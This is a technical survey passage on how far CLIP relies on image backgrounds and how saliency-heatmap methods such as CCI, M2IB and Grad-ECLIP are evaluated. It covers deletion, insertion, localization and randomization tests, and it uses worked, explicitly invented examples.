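CLIP's measured reliance on the background varies between papers, even on the same dataset. On Waterbirds, ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy was 47.7 percent in Gandelsman and colleagues' test but 83.6 percent in Rubinstein and colleagues' test. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1 percent for OpenAI's CLIP, with waterbirds on land as the worst group instead of landbirds on water. Different category names may explain some of these differences.

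### Cluster-based Concept Importance

These comparisons give averages over many photographs. Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), the method from Agarwal and colleagues that did better than CLIP Surgery on deletion and insertion tests, estimates how much each region of one photograph contributed to its score:

1. Group the patch embeddings into $K$ clusters $C_1,\dots,C_K$ with K-means, an algorithm that puts similar vectors together. The researchers use $K=7$.
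2. For each cluster $C_k$ in turn, change the attention scores before the softmax in every layer and head, so that its patches get a weight of zero:

$$\hat A^{l}_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if patch } j \text{ is in } C_k\\ A^{l}_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

3. Record the drop $\Delta s_k$ in the image's cosine with the text, and give every patch in cluster $k$ the value

$$w_k=\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j\Delta s_j}$$

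Suppose a photograph shows a water ouzel, a small bird that lives by streams, and K-means finds three clusters. The cosine with "water ouzel" is 0.30.

| Blocked cluster | New cosine | Drop | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Water | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Rocks | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The bird contributed most to the match, but the water also contributed. As with rescaled similarity maps, dividing by the total hides how large the differences were. Blocking one cluster at a time can also miss evidence that two clusters share. If either the bird or the water is enough for a high score, blocking only one of them barely changes the score.

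Blocking attention avoids the grey or black areas that ordinary masks add to a picture. Agarwal and colleagues describe blocking it in every layer in their main paper, but only in the final block in their supplement. If attention is blocked only there, patches of water could already contain information about the bird, and the method would underestimate the bird's contribution.

### Sorting CLIP's errors

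Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to find out how many of ViT-B/16's mistakes come from the background. For each misclassified photograph, they made a heatmap for the label CLIP chose. A separate system, GroundedSAM, outlined the foreground from a prompt containing the correct class name and the words "foreground objects". If the heatmap overlapped mainly with the foreground, they called the error foreground-driven, and otherwise background-driven. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o judged whether the correct and predicted classes of each foreground-driven error look alike. If so, the error counted as a fine-grained confusion, such as calling a chimpanzee a siamang (a kind of gibbon).

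They report 9.1 percent background-driven errors on ImageNet and 6.7 percent on CounterAnimal (6.23 percent on its easy group and 7.26 percent on its hard group). Fine-grained confusions were much more common, at 46.6 percent on ImageNet and 60.4 percent on CounterAnimal.

These percentages don't all have the same denominator. CLIP misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones, so 60.4 percent can't be a share of all photographs. A workshop version of the paper defines it as a share of foreground-driven errors. The denominator for background-driven errors is less clear. It is probably all errors, but the conclusion is similar if it is all photographs:

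| Percentage of all photographs | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 32.1 | 46.6 | 14.5 |
| Background-driven, if reported as a share of errors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Background-driven, if reported as a share of photographs | 6.23 | 7.26 | 1.03 |

Background-driven errors therefore account for at most a tenth of the gap. That is far less than the 43 percent that disappeared when Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background, although they used a larger network.

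#### What counts as background

Several features of the procedure may keep the count low. GroundedSAM is prompted to find foreground objects in general, so when CLIP calls a polar bear a "bucket" because of a bucket in the picture, the error counts as foreground-driven. In a localization test, that bucket would be outside the named object. Agarwal and colleagues compared the masks with hand-drawn ones on 12,419 ImageNet photographs and found an average IoU of 0.93, so extra objects can't make up much of the mask in most pictures. They may be more common in the pictures that CLIP gets wrong.

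IoU also favours small regions. Suppose a bird covers 20 of 196 patches, and the bright part of the heatmap covers 10 patches of bird and 20 of water. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{bird}}=\frac{10}{40}=0.25,\qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{background}}=\frac{20}{186}=0.11$$

If the larger overlap determines the error type, this error counts as foreground-driven even though two thirds of the bright area is water. This is less likely with CCI because its clusters often cover large areas, but it is still possible.

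The fine-grained label has a weaker basis than the masks because the published prompt gives GPT-4o the two class names but not the photograph. Its answer shows that chimpanzees generally look like siamangs, but not that this resemblance caused CLIP's mistake in this picture.

The count also depends on CCI. On misclassified Waterbirds images, the average background value was 0.164 in CCI's maps and 0.042 in maps from Gandelsman and colleagues' method. Agarwal and colleagues take the higher value as a sign that CCI is better at finding background reliance, but no independent measurement shows which value is closer to the truth.

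### COVAR

CounterAnimal has only two backgrounds per animal and doesn't control for pose or size. Agarwal and colleagues therefore created COVAR (Controlled Variants), which puts the same object on many backgrounds. It starts from 50 photographs of each of 33 ImageNet classes, such as African elephants and street signs. They used an image-editing model, Emu2, to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds, including a desert, a railway track and a living room, making 33,000 pictures.

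ViT-B/16's accuracy averaged 23.78 points lower on these pictures than on the originals. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The drop also depends on the network. For barn spiders, it was about 20 points with ViT-B/16 and 80 with ViT-B/32.

Each edited picture also has eleven altered versions, such as flips, rotations, new viewpoints and a smaller object, which bring the total to 396,000. The researchers tested 18 models, including several from the related SigLIP family. The table gives the accuracy and reported rate of background-driven errors, in percent, for nine of them.

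| Model | Training data | New backgrounds, accuracy | Background-driven | Smaller object, accuracy | Background-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
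| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/32 | WebLI | 54.8 | 36.0 | 25.6 | 45.7 |

Across all 18 models, the background-driven rate ranged from 14.0 to 36.0 percent with new backgrounds, and from 28.4 to 50.7 percent when the object was also smaller. A new viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as a smaller object did, but for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 the background-driven rate rose only to 16.8 percent. Making the object smaller therefore seems to increase reliance on context more than changing the viewpoint does. In one example, CLIP recognized an elephant beside a railway track, but when the elephant was smaller, CLIP called it a freight car and the heatmap moved from the elephant to the background.

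Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches and carefully selected training data reduce reliance on the background, but that a larger network alone isn't enough. The figures support the point about network size better than the other two. Smaller patches lowered the rate for the DataComp networks from 23.6 to 14.2 percent, but the rate for OpenAI's networks rose slightly, from 14.0 to 15.6 percent. With ViT-B/32, the carefully selected DataComp data gave a higher rate than OpenAI's data.

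### A large drop with few background-driven errors

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8 percent of the pictures with new backgrounds. If the background caused 15.6 percent of those errors, background-driven errors made up 7.5 percent of all pictures, less than a third of the 23.78-point drop. If 15.6 percent is instead a share of all pictures, about a third of the drop is still unexplained.

Some of the remaining loss of accuracy may come from the editing. Emu2 was instructed to leave the object unchanged, and 41 people rated its success at this 4.86 out of 5 on average. But people who recognize a lizard may not notice a small change to its scales that affects which lizard class CLIP chooses. A control could use Emu2 to replace each background with another typical one, such as a different stream for a water ouzel. Any loss of accuracy there would come mostly from the editing.

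The other likely reason is the difference between needing context and being misled by it. Suppose CLIP's scores for a polar bear are the sums of these made-up contributions:

| Background | "Polar bear" | "Brown bear" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.22 from the animal + 0.05 from the snow = 0.27 | 0.24 from the animal | Polar bear |
| Grass | 0.22 from the animal | 0.24 from the animal | Brown bear |

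Replacing the snow with grass causes the error, even though the grass adds nothing to the "brown bear" score. The heatmap for the wrong label marks only the animal, so the error counts as foreground-driven, and GPT-4o would probably classify it as a fine-grained confusion. CLIP relied on the background in the photographs it classified correctly, which an analysis of its errors leaves out. This could also explain why removing backgrounds from CounterAnimal narrowed the gap more than the CCI diagnosis suggests.

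In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to the background lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy on photographs of loggerhead turtles from 84.6 to 30.8 percent. This suggests that CLIP needed the background, though the noise itself could also have hurt accuracy. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to choose between "spider" and "crab", and it was right for only about 42 percent of spiders on a beach. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the beach probably counted as evidence for "crab".

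In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) show the background helping a CLIP model in one photograph and misleading it in another. The model labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46 percent confidence, but recognized the car in the full photograph with 80 percent confidence. It recognized an apple in the crop with 99 percent confidence, but called the full photograph a tennis ball with 89 percent confidence. They object to treating every link between an object and its background as spurious. Their method classifies both the crop and the full image and keeps the more confident answer, which improved zero-shot accuracy on all their datasets.

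Removing the background corrects some of CLIP's errors and introduces others, and average accuracy can't separate these effects because they offset each other. Measuring how often CLIP depends on context would require hiding the background in photographs it classifies correctly and counting how many answers change.

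## Whether a heatmap on the background is an error or a true report

CLIP relies on the background in some photographs and hardly at all in others, so a heatmap that highlights the background can be right or wrong. Researchers also disagree about whether a map for "boat" should mark the boat or whatever raised the similarity score.

### Two standards for a correct heatmap

Li and colleagues treat a map that misses the object as an error. They write that CLIP's tendency to highlight the background more than the object "contradicts human perception". They also give two arguments that don't depend on what people expect. First, older classifiers, like CLIP, learned from labels for whole images, yet their class activation maps marked the object. Second, the stray bright spots in CLIP's maps appear even when the text is empty, so they can't be evidence about a particular word.

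These are good arguments against the raw similarity map. But Li and colleagues also take its negative mSC as a sign that the model itself favours the background. This doesn't follow, because the final patch tokens have no effect on the image-text similarity score. If CLIP did rely on the sea, it would still do so after CLIP Surgery had moved the highlighting to the boat.

The other standard is faithfulness. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that if a model has learned a shortcut and the map correctly highlights it, a user may call the map bad because it isn't the map they expected. Changing the map to highlight the object instead would hide the shortcut.

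The heatmap alone can't show whether highlighting on the background is an error or a true report. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) point out in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* that high values in an irrelevant area can come from a poor attribution method or from a flawed model.

The raw similarity map fails by both standards. It misses the object, and Moeller and colleagues found that deleting patches in the order the map ranks them lowered CLIP's score less than deleting them at random. If the map marks the sea in a photograph where CLIP did use the sea, it is right mostly by luck. Maps from methods that trace the score itself could be correct when they mark the background, so the question is still open for those methods.

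### Scores on both kinds of test

Zhao and colleagues ran most of the methods on ImageNet photographs with ViT-B/16, and Agarwal and colleagues added CCI, which blocks attention to one group of patches at a time. M2IB, by Wang, Rudner and Wilson, adds noise to CLIP's features to find which ones CLIP depends on. Higher scores are better in every column except deletion.

| Method | Pointing game | Mask overlap | Deletion | Insertion |
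|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.122 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| M2IB | 0.264 | 0.147 | 0.363 | 0.335 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| GAME | 0.471 | 0.089 | 0.336 | 0.361 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.347 | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.287 | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | – | – | 0.181 | 0.418 |

CLIP Surgery covers objects best, but its brightest point lies outside the object in 42 percent of the photographs, compared with 11 percent for Grad-ECLIP, which covers less of the object. The two localization tests therefore rank these methods in opposite order, even though both tests use the same hand-drawn masks.

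Excluding CCI, the pointing game and insertion rank the methods in almost the same order. Only M2IB and MaskCLIP swap places, and their insertion scores differ by about 0.001. So on these photographs, methods whose brightest point is on the object also tend to find the pixels that CLIP relies on. This would be expected if CLIP mostly recognizes ImageNet objects from the objects' own pixels. ImageNet averages are therefore a poor way to choose between the two standards, which differ only for photographs where CLIP relies on something other than the object.

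The gap is wider for COCO captions, which often describe a whole scene. Zhao and colleagues had CLIP find the right caption for a picture while they deleted its pixels in the order each map ranked them. CLIP Surgery's deletion score was 0.238, the highest and therefore worst of the methods tested. Even the last-layer attention map, which ignores the text, did better at 0.192. MaskCLIP scored 0.152 and Grad-ECLIP 0.155.

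CCI scored 0.068 on the same task. Agarwal and colleagues probably reused the baseline scores from Zhao and colleagues, since the two sets match to three decimals. Agarwal and colleagues replace deleted pixels with random noise, so CCI's lead is fair only if the baselines were tested with the same replacement.

CCI's result also casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' view that CLIP Surgery does badly on deletion because its maps are so even. CCI's maps are at least as even. They have seven clusters, so an average cluster covers 28 of the 196 patches, or 14 percent of the picture, and all its patches have the same value. At 0.5 percent of the pixels per step, deleting an average cluster takes about 29 steps, and the order of deletion within it is nearly arbitrary. CCI still has the best score, so evenness alone can't explain CLIP Surgery's poor result. CLIP Surgery's bright regions probably match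 the word better than they match the parts of the image CLIP used.

The published p-values are little help in judging whether these rankings would hold on other pictures. Zhao and colleagues report $p<0.001$ for Grad-ECLIP's lead in deletion over the next-best method, MaskCLIP, but their test pairs the steps of two average curves, not individual photographs. Neighbouring steps are nearly the same measurement, so a hundred steps provide fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

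### M2IB and the information bottleneck

An information bottleneck keeps as little information as possible while preserving what a task needs. M2IB applies this idea to one image and one text at a time. It takes the features $f$ at one layer of the image encoder and mixes them with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z=\lambda\odot f+\sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon$$

Where $\lambda$ is 1 the feature passes unchanged, and where it is 0 only noise of strength $\sigma$ remains. The rest of CLIP turns $z$ into an image embedding $g(z)$. M2IB then adjusts $\lambda$ to maximize

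$$\mathbb E\big[\cos(g(z),F_T)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term is the average match with the text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of $z$ is from pure noise, so it is large when $z$ carries a lot of information about the image. $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping that information. Areas whose information is kept are bright in the heatmap. The same procedure works on the text encoder, with the image held fixed.

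The choice of $\beta$ can determine whether the background appears in the heatmap. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that keeping the boat's features raises the cosine by 0.10, keeping the water's raises it by 0.03, and each adds 0.4 to KL. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for each region is 0.04, so M2IB keeps the boat and drops the water. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.02 and M2IB keeps both, even though CLIP used the water to the same extent in both cases.

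Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are sensitive to $\beta$, $\sigma$ and the choice of layer. They also found that a map for "sea" or "bridge" sometimes marked only part of the thing named. They write that the map should include all of it, but suggest that CLIP probably relied on only a few patches in those cases. If so, the partial map correctly showed the patches CLIP used.

M2IB led nearly all the image tests in the paper that introduced it, by Wang and colleagues, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests its deletion score was worse than Grad-CAM's. The two papers used different networks (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) and different measures. One of Wang and colleagues' tests multiplies the image by the heatmap and records how far its cosine with the text falls. This test suits M2IB, which has the similar objective of keeping the cosine high while discarding as much information as it can.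 Wang and colleagues also show how to choose M2IB's settings with a retraining test, which is another of the measures they report.

### What happens when a test removes pixels

In a deletion test, accuracy can fall because evidence was removed, as the test assumes, or because the altered image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value can confound the results, and that scores depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted or the correct class. Piece size may partly explain why Cui and Fan, who used coarser steps, disagreed with Zhao and colleagues about Grad-ECLIP's spatial weight.

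Removing a region can also add evidence. Wang and colleagues cite the argument that a mask's shape leaks information. A dog-shaped grey hole still looks like a dog, so "dog" may keep a fairly high score after every pixel of the dog is removed.

These tests also favour methods that work by masking. CCI builds its map from drops in the score, and the deletion test rates maps higher when they predict drops in accuracy. CCI's advantage would probably be larger if it masked pixels instead of blocking attention.

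Wang and colleagues' results for text show how large the advantage can be. They removed the half of the words that each method ranked lowest in chest X-ray captions, then counted how often the match with the image improved. It improved for 57.2 percent of the pairs with RISE, which uses random masks, and for 35.5 percent with M2IB. They attribute this to short texts having few possible masks, so a masking method can try most of them and keep the best.

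Their retraining test reversed this order. They removed the highest-ranked parts from a set of training pairs, fine-tuned CLIP on what was left, and compared its loss on intact pairs with the loss after ordinary fine-tuning. On the same captions, the loss was 16.3 percent higher with M2IB and 12.1 percent higher with RISE. For ordinary web photographs, it was 10.6 percent higher with M2IB and 7.7 percent higher with the method of Chefer and colleagues.

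Retraining avoids running the original CLIP on damaged pictures, but the test then measures whether the highlighted areas contain information found nowhere else in the pictures, which the original network may not have used. If boats nearly always appear on water, a network trained on pictures with the boats removed can learn to match "boat" with the water. The loss then rises little even if the original CLIP relied entirely on the boats.

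### Object masks assume the answer

A localization test avoids unnatural pictures but treats the object's outline as the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues say that their pointing and overlap tests do not measure faithfulness. Wang and colleagues say that even a perfect explanation can get a low localization score if the model is poor at extracting useful information. M2IB's best overlap on chest X-rays was 22.6 percent, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned only a rough link between X-rays and medical notes.

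A method can also score high on localization by suppressing context that CLIP used. Grad-ECLIP's merged attention heads and CLIP Surgery's feature surgery may both have this effect.

Judging maps by eye has the same bias. Agarwal and colleagues praise CCI both for maps that follow objects closely and for showing that CLIP recognized a water ouzel from the water. Both can be correct, but then following the object isn't in itself a sign of quality. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for detecting AI-generated pictures, warns that readers can't tell an informative map from a spatial prior, a tendency to mark certain positions, by looking at a few samples. Photographers often put the subject in the middle, which probably helped Chen and colleagues' blurred central spot beat Grad-CAM.

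### Randomization checks

An edge detector can draw a convincing outline of a dog without using CLIP. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a saliency map depends on the model's training. The check replaces the trained weights with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

Some saliency methods produce nearly the same map after part of the model is randomized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, an older image classifier. For a method called SplitLRP, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 1.00. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a reporting checklist, advises against relying on such a method alone for strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

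Wang and colleagues applied the check to CLIP by randomizing its layers one after another, from last to first. M2IB's maps changed for both images and text, and the change appeared larger once the randomization reached layer 9, where they had inserted the noise. They also report that M2IB's maps of chest X-rays were more accurate with a CLIP fine-tuned on X-rays than with the original. Although the evidence consists of example maps, it makes edge detection alone an unlikely explanation for M2IB's results.

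The raw similarity map doesn't explain the score, but it would almost certainly pass the check because it depends on the weights of every layer. A stricter check would randomize only the final patch tokens of a vision transformer, which can't affect the score. A faithful map should stay the same, but the similarity map would turn to noise. Grad-ECLIP and GAME would pass, since neither uses those tokens.

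*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers of a vision model and measures how much the map changes as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. A map with its values inverted has a correlation of −1 with the original, so this measure gives a change of zero and couldn't detect the reversal of object and background that affects CLIP. Keeping the sign of the correlation would fix this.

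### Pictures with a known answer

Researchers can get around these problems by building images in which they know what the model should use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* does this with synthetic images whose backgrounds carry no information about the class. Using the background doesn't help a model classify these images, so heat there counts as an error. But a method that marks objects whatever the model does would also pass this test. Researchers therefore also need images in which the background determines the answer and the map should mark it.

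Waterbirds comes close, but nobody knows how much of each of CLIP's errors there the background caused.

CLIP's sensitivity to written words allows a test that needs no training. One could write "boat" on a wall behind a parked car, measure how far the image's cosine similarity with "boat" rises, and then paint over the word. If the similarity falls back, the writing caused the rise, and a faithful map for "boat" has to mark the wall. gScoreCAM highlighted the "iPod" label on Chen and colleagues' apple, but there the label was on the main object. Putting the word in the background would show which of the other methods can mark something other than the main object.

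### Three photographs with the same heatmap

People can easily find a reason for a map after seeing it. Zhao and colleagues' map for "standing" in a snowy scene marked a person's legs and some sticks in the background. They suggest that CLIP probably treats the sticks as standing in the snow. That may be true, and painting out the sticks and scoring the picture again would test it.

Suppose three photographs show a boat on water, and in each the heatmap for "boat" is bright on the water and dark on the boat. The table gives invented cosine similarities between the text "boat" and four versions of each photograph.

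| Version | Photograph A | Photograph B | Photograph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Boat hidden | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Water hidden | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Both hidden | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In photograph A, hiding the water lowers the cosine similarity by 0.01 and hiding the boat lowers it by 0.14. CLIP relied mainly on the boat, so a heatmap that highlights the water is wrong. In photograph B, hiding the water lowers the similarity by 0.10 and hiding the boat lowers it by 0.03. The same heatmap is correct for this photograph, and a method that moved the highlighting to the boat would make it less accurate.

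Photograph C shows why the last row is necessary. Hiding only the boat or only the water lowers the score by just 0.02, which suggests that neither matters, but hiding both lowers it by 0.15. Either region is enough for a high score, so a map that marks only the water leaves out half of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues concede that a ranking of regions can't perfectly show both what is necessary for a score and what is sufficient for it.

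A drop in one cosine can still mislead, because a damaged picture may match every text less well, so it helps to compare the drop with that of another label. Suppose that hiding the water in photograph B lowers the cosine with "car" only from 0.18 to 0.17. The lead of "boat" over "car" then shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03, so the water contributed to that lead. If the cosine with "car" had fallen by 0.10, as the cosine with "boat" did, the lead would have stayed at 0.12, and the water would not have affected the choice between the two labels.

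Photograph A's heatmap may also show correctly which tokens CLIP used but be misleading about which pixels mattered. The class token could have collected its evidence for the boat from the token of a water patch that stores information about the whole image. A map from GAME or the decomposition would rightly mark that token, although the water pixels under it contributed nothing. To test this, one can block the class token's attention to the bright patches in the last few layers only, and separately hide the same patches at the input. If blocking attention lowers the score sharply but hiding the patches hardly changes it, the heatmap marks a place where CLIP stored information about the boat.

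### Checking a heatmap on the background

A reader with such a map can check it in a few steps, most of which need only CLIP's scores.

1. Find out what the method measures. The similarity map, MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery show where features match the word, so heat on the background is only a hint about where to look. GAME, Grad-ECLIP and CCI start from the score or an approximation to it, and their background heat deserves a test.
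2. Draw the map again for an empty text and for something absent, such as "piano", and compare the values before rescaling. If the same areas are equally bright, they have little to do with "boat".
3. Score the four versions in the table above. Cover each region with a rectangle where possible, since an exact outline gives away the object's shape, and try at least two fillings, such as a blur and a plain colour. Also hide a dark area of the same size as the bright one. If the cosine falls as far as before, the map has not picked out anything special.
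4. Repeat the comparison with the labels that CLIP might have chosen instead.
5. Repeat it on many photographs before concluding that CLIP has a general habit.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) observes that most studies that use heatmaps to examine shortcuts go image by image, without a statistical test over the dataset. Its method divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the average rankings of three models. A simpler test, which needs no heatmaps, is to collect CLIP's most common predictions for each background, as Agarwal and colleagues did in COVAR. CLIP often predicted "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car" for railway tracks and "chimpanzee" for a tropical forest, although most of the objects in those pictures were something else.

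If the background does matter, a heatmap still doesn't show which of its properties CLIP used. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that heatmaps make it hard to separate overlapping cues, such as a background's texture and a colour cast. *From What to How* (2025) instead attributes CLIP's output to learned components inside the network, each of which responds to a recognizable concept. In a test on melanoma detection, this exposed a reliance on red backgrounds. An ordinary heatmap could have marked the same area without revealing that the colour was responsible. Recolouring the background while keeping its texture would test whether colour is the cause.
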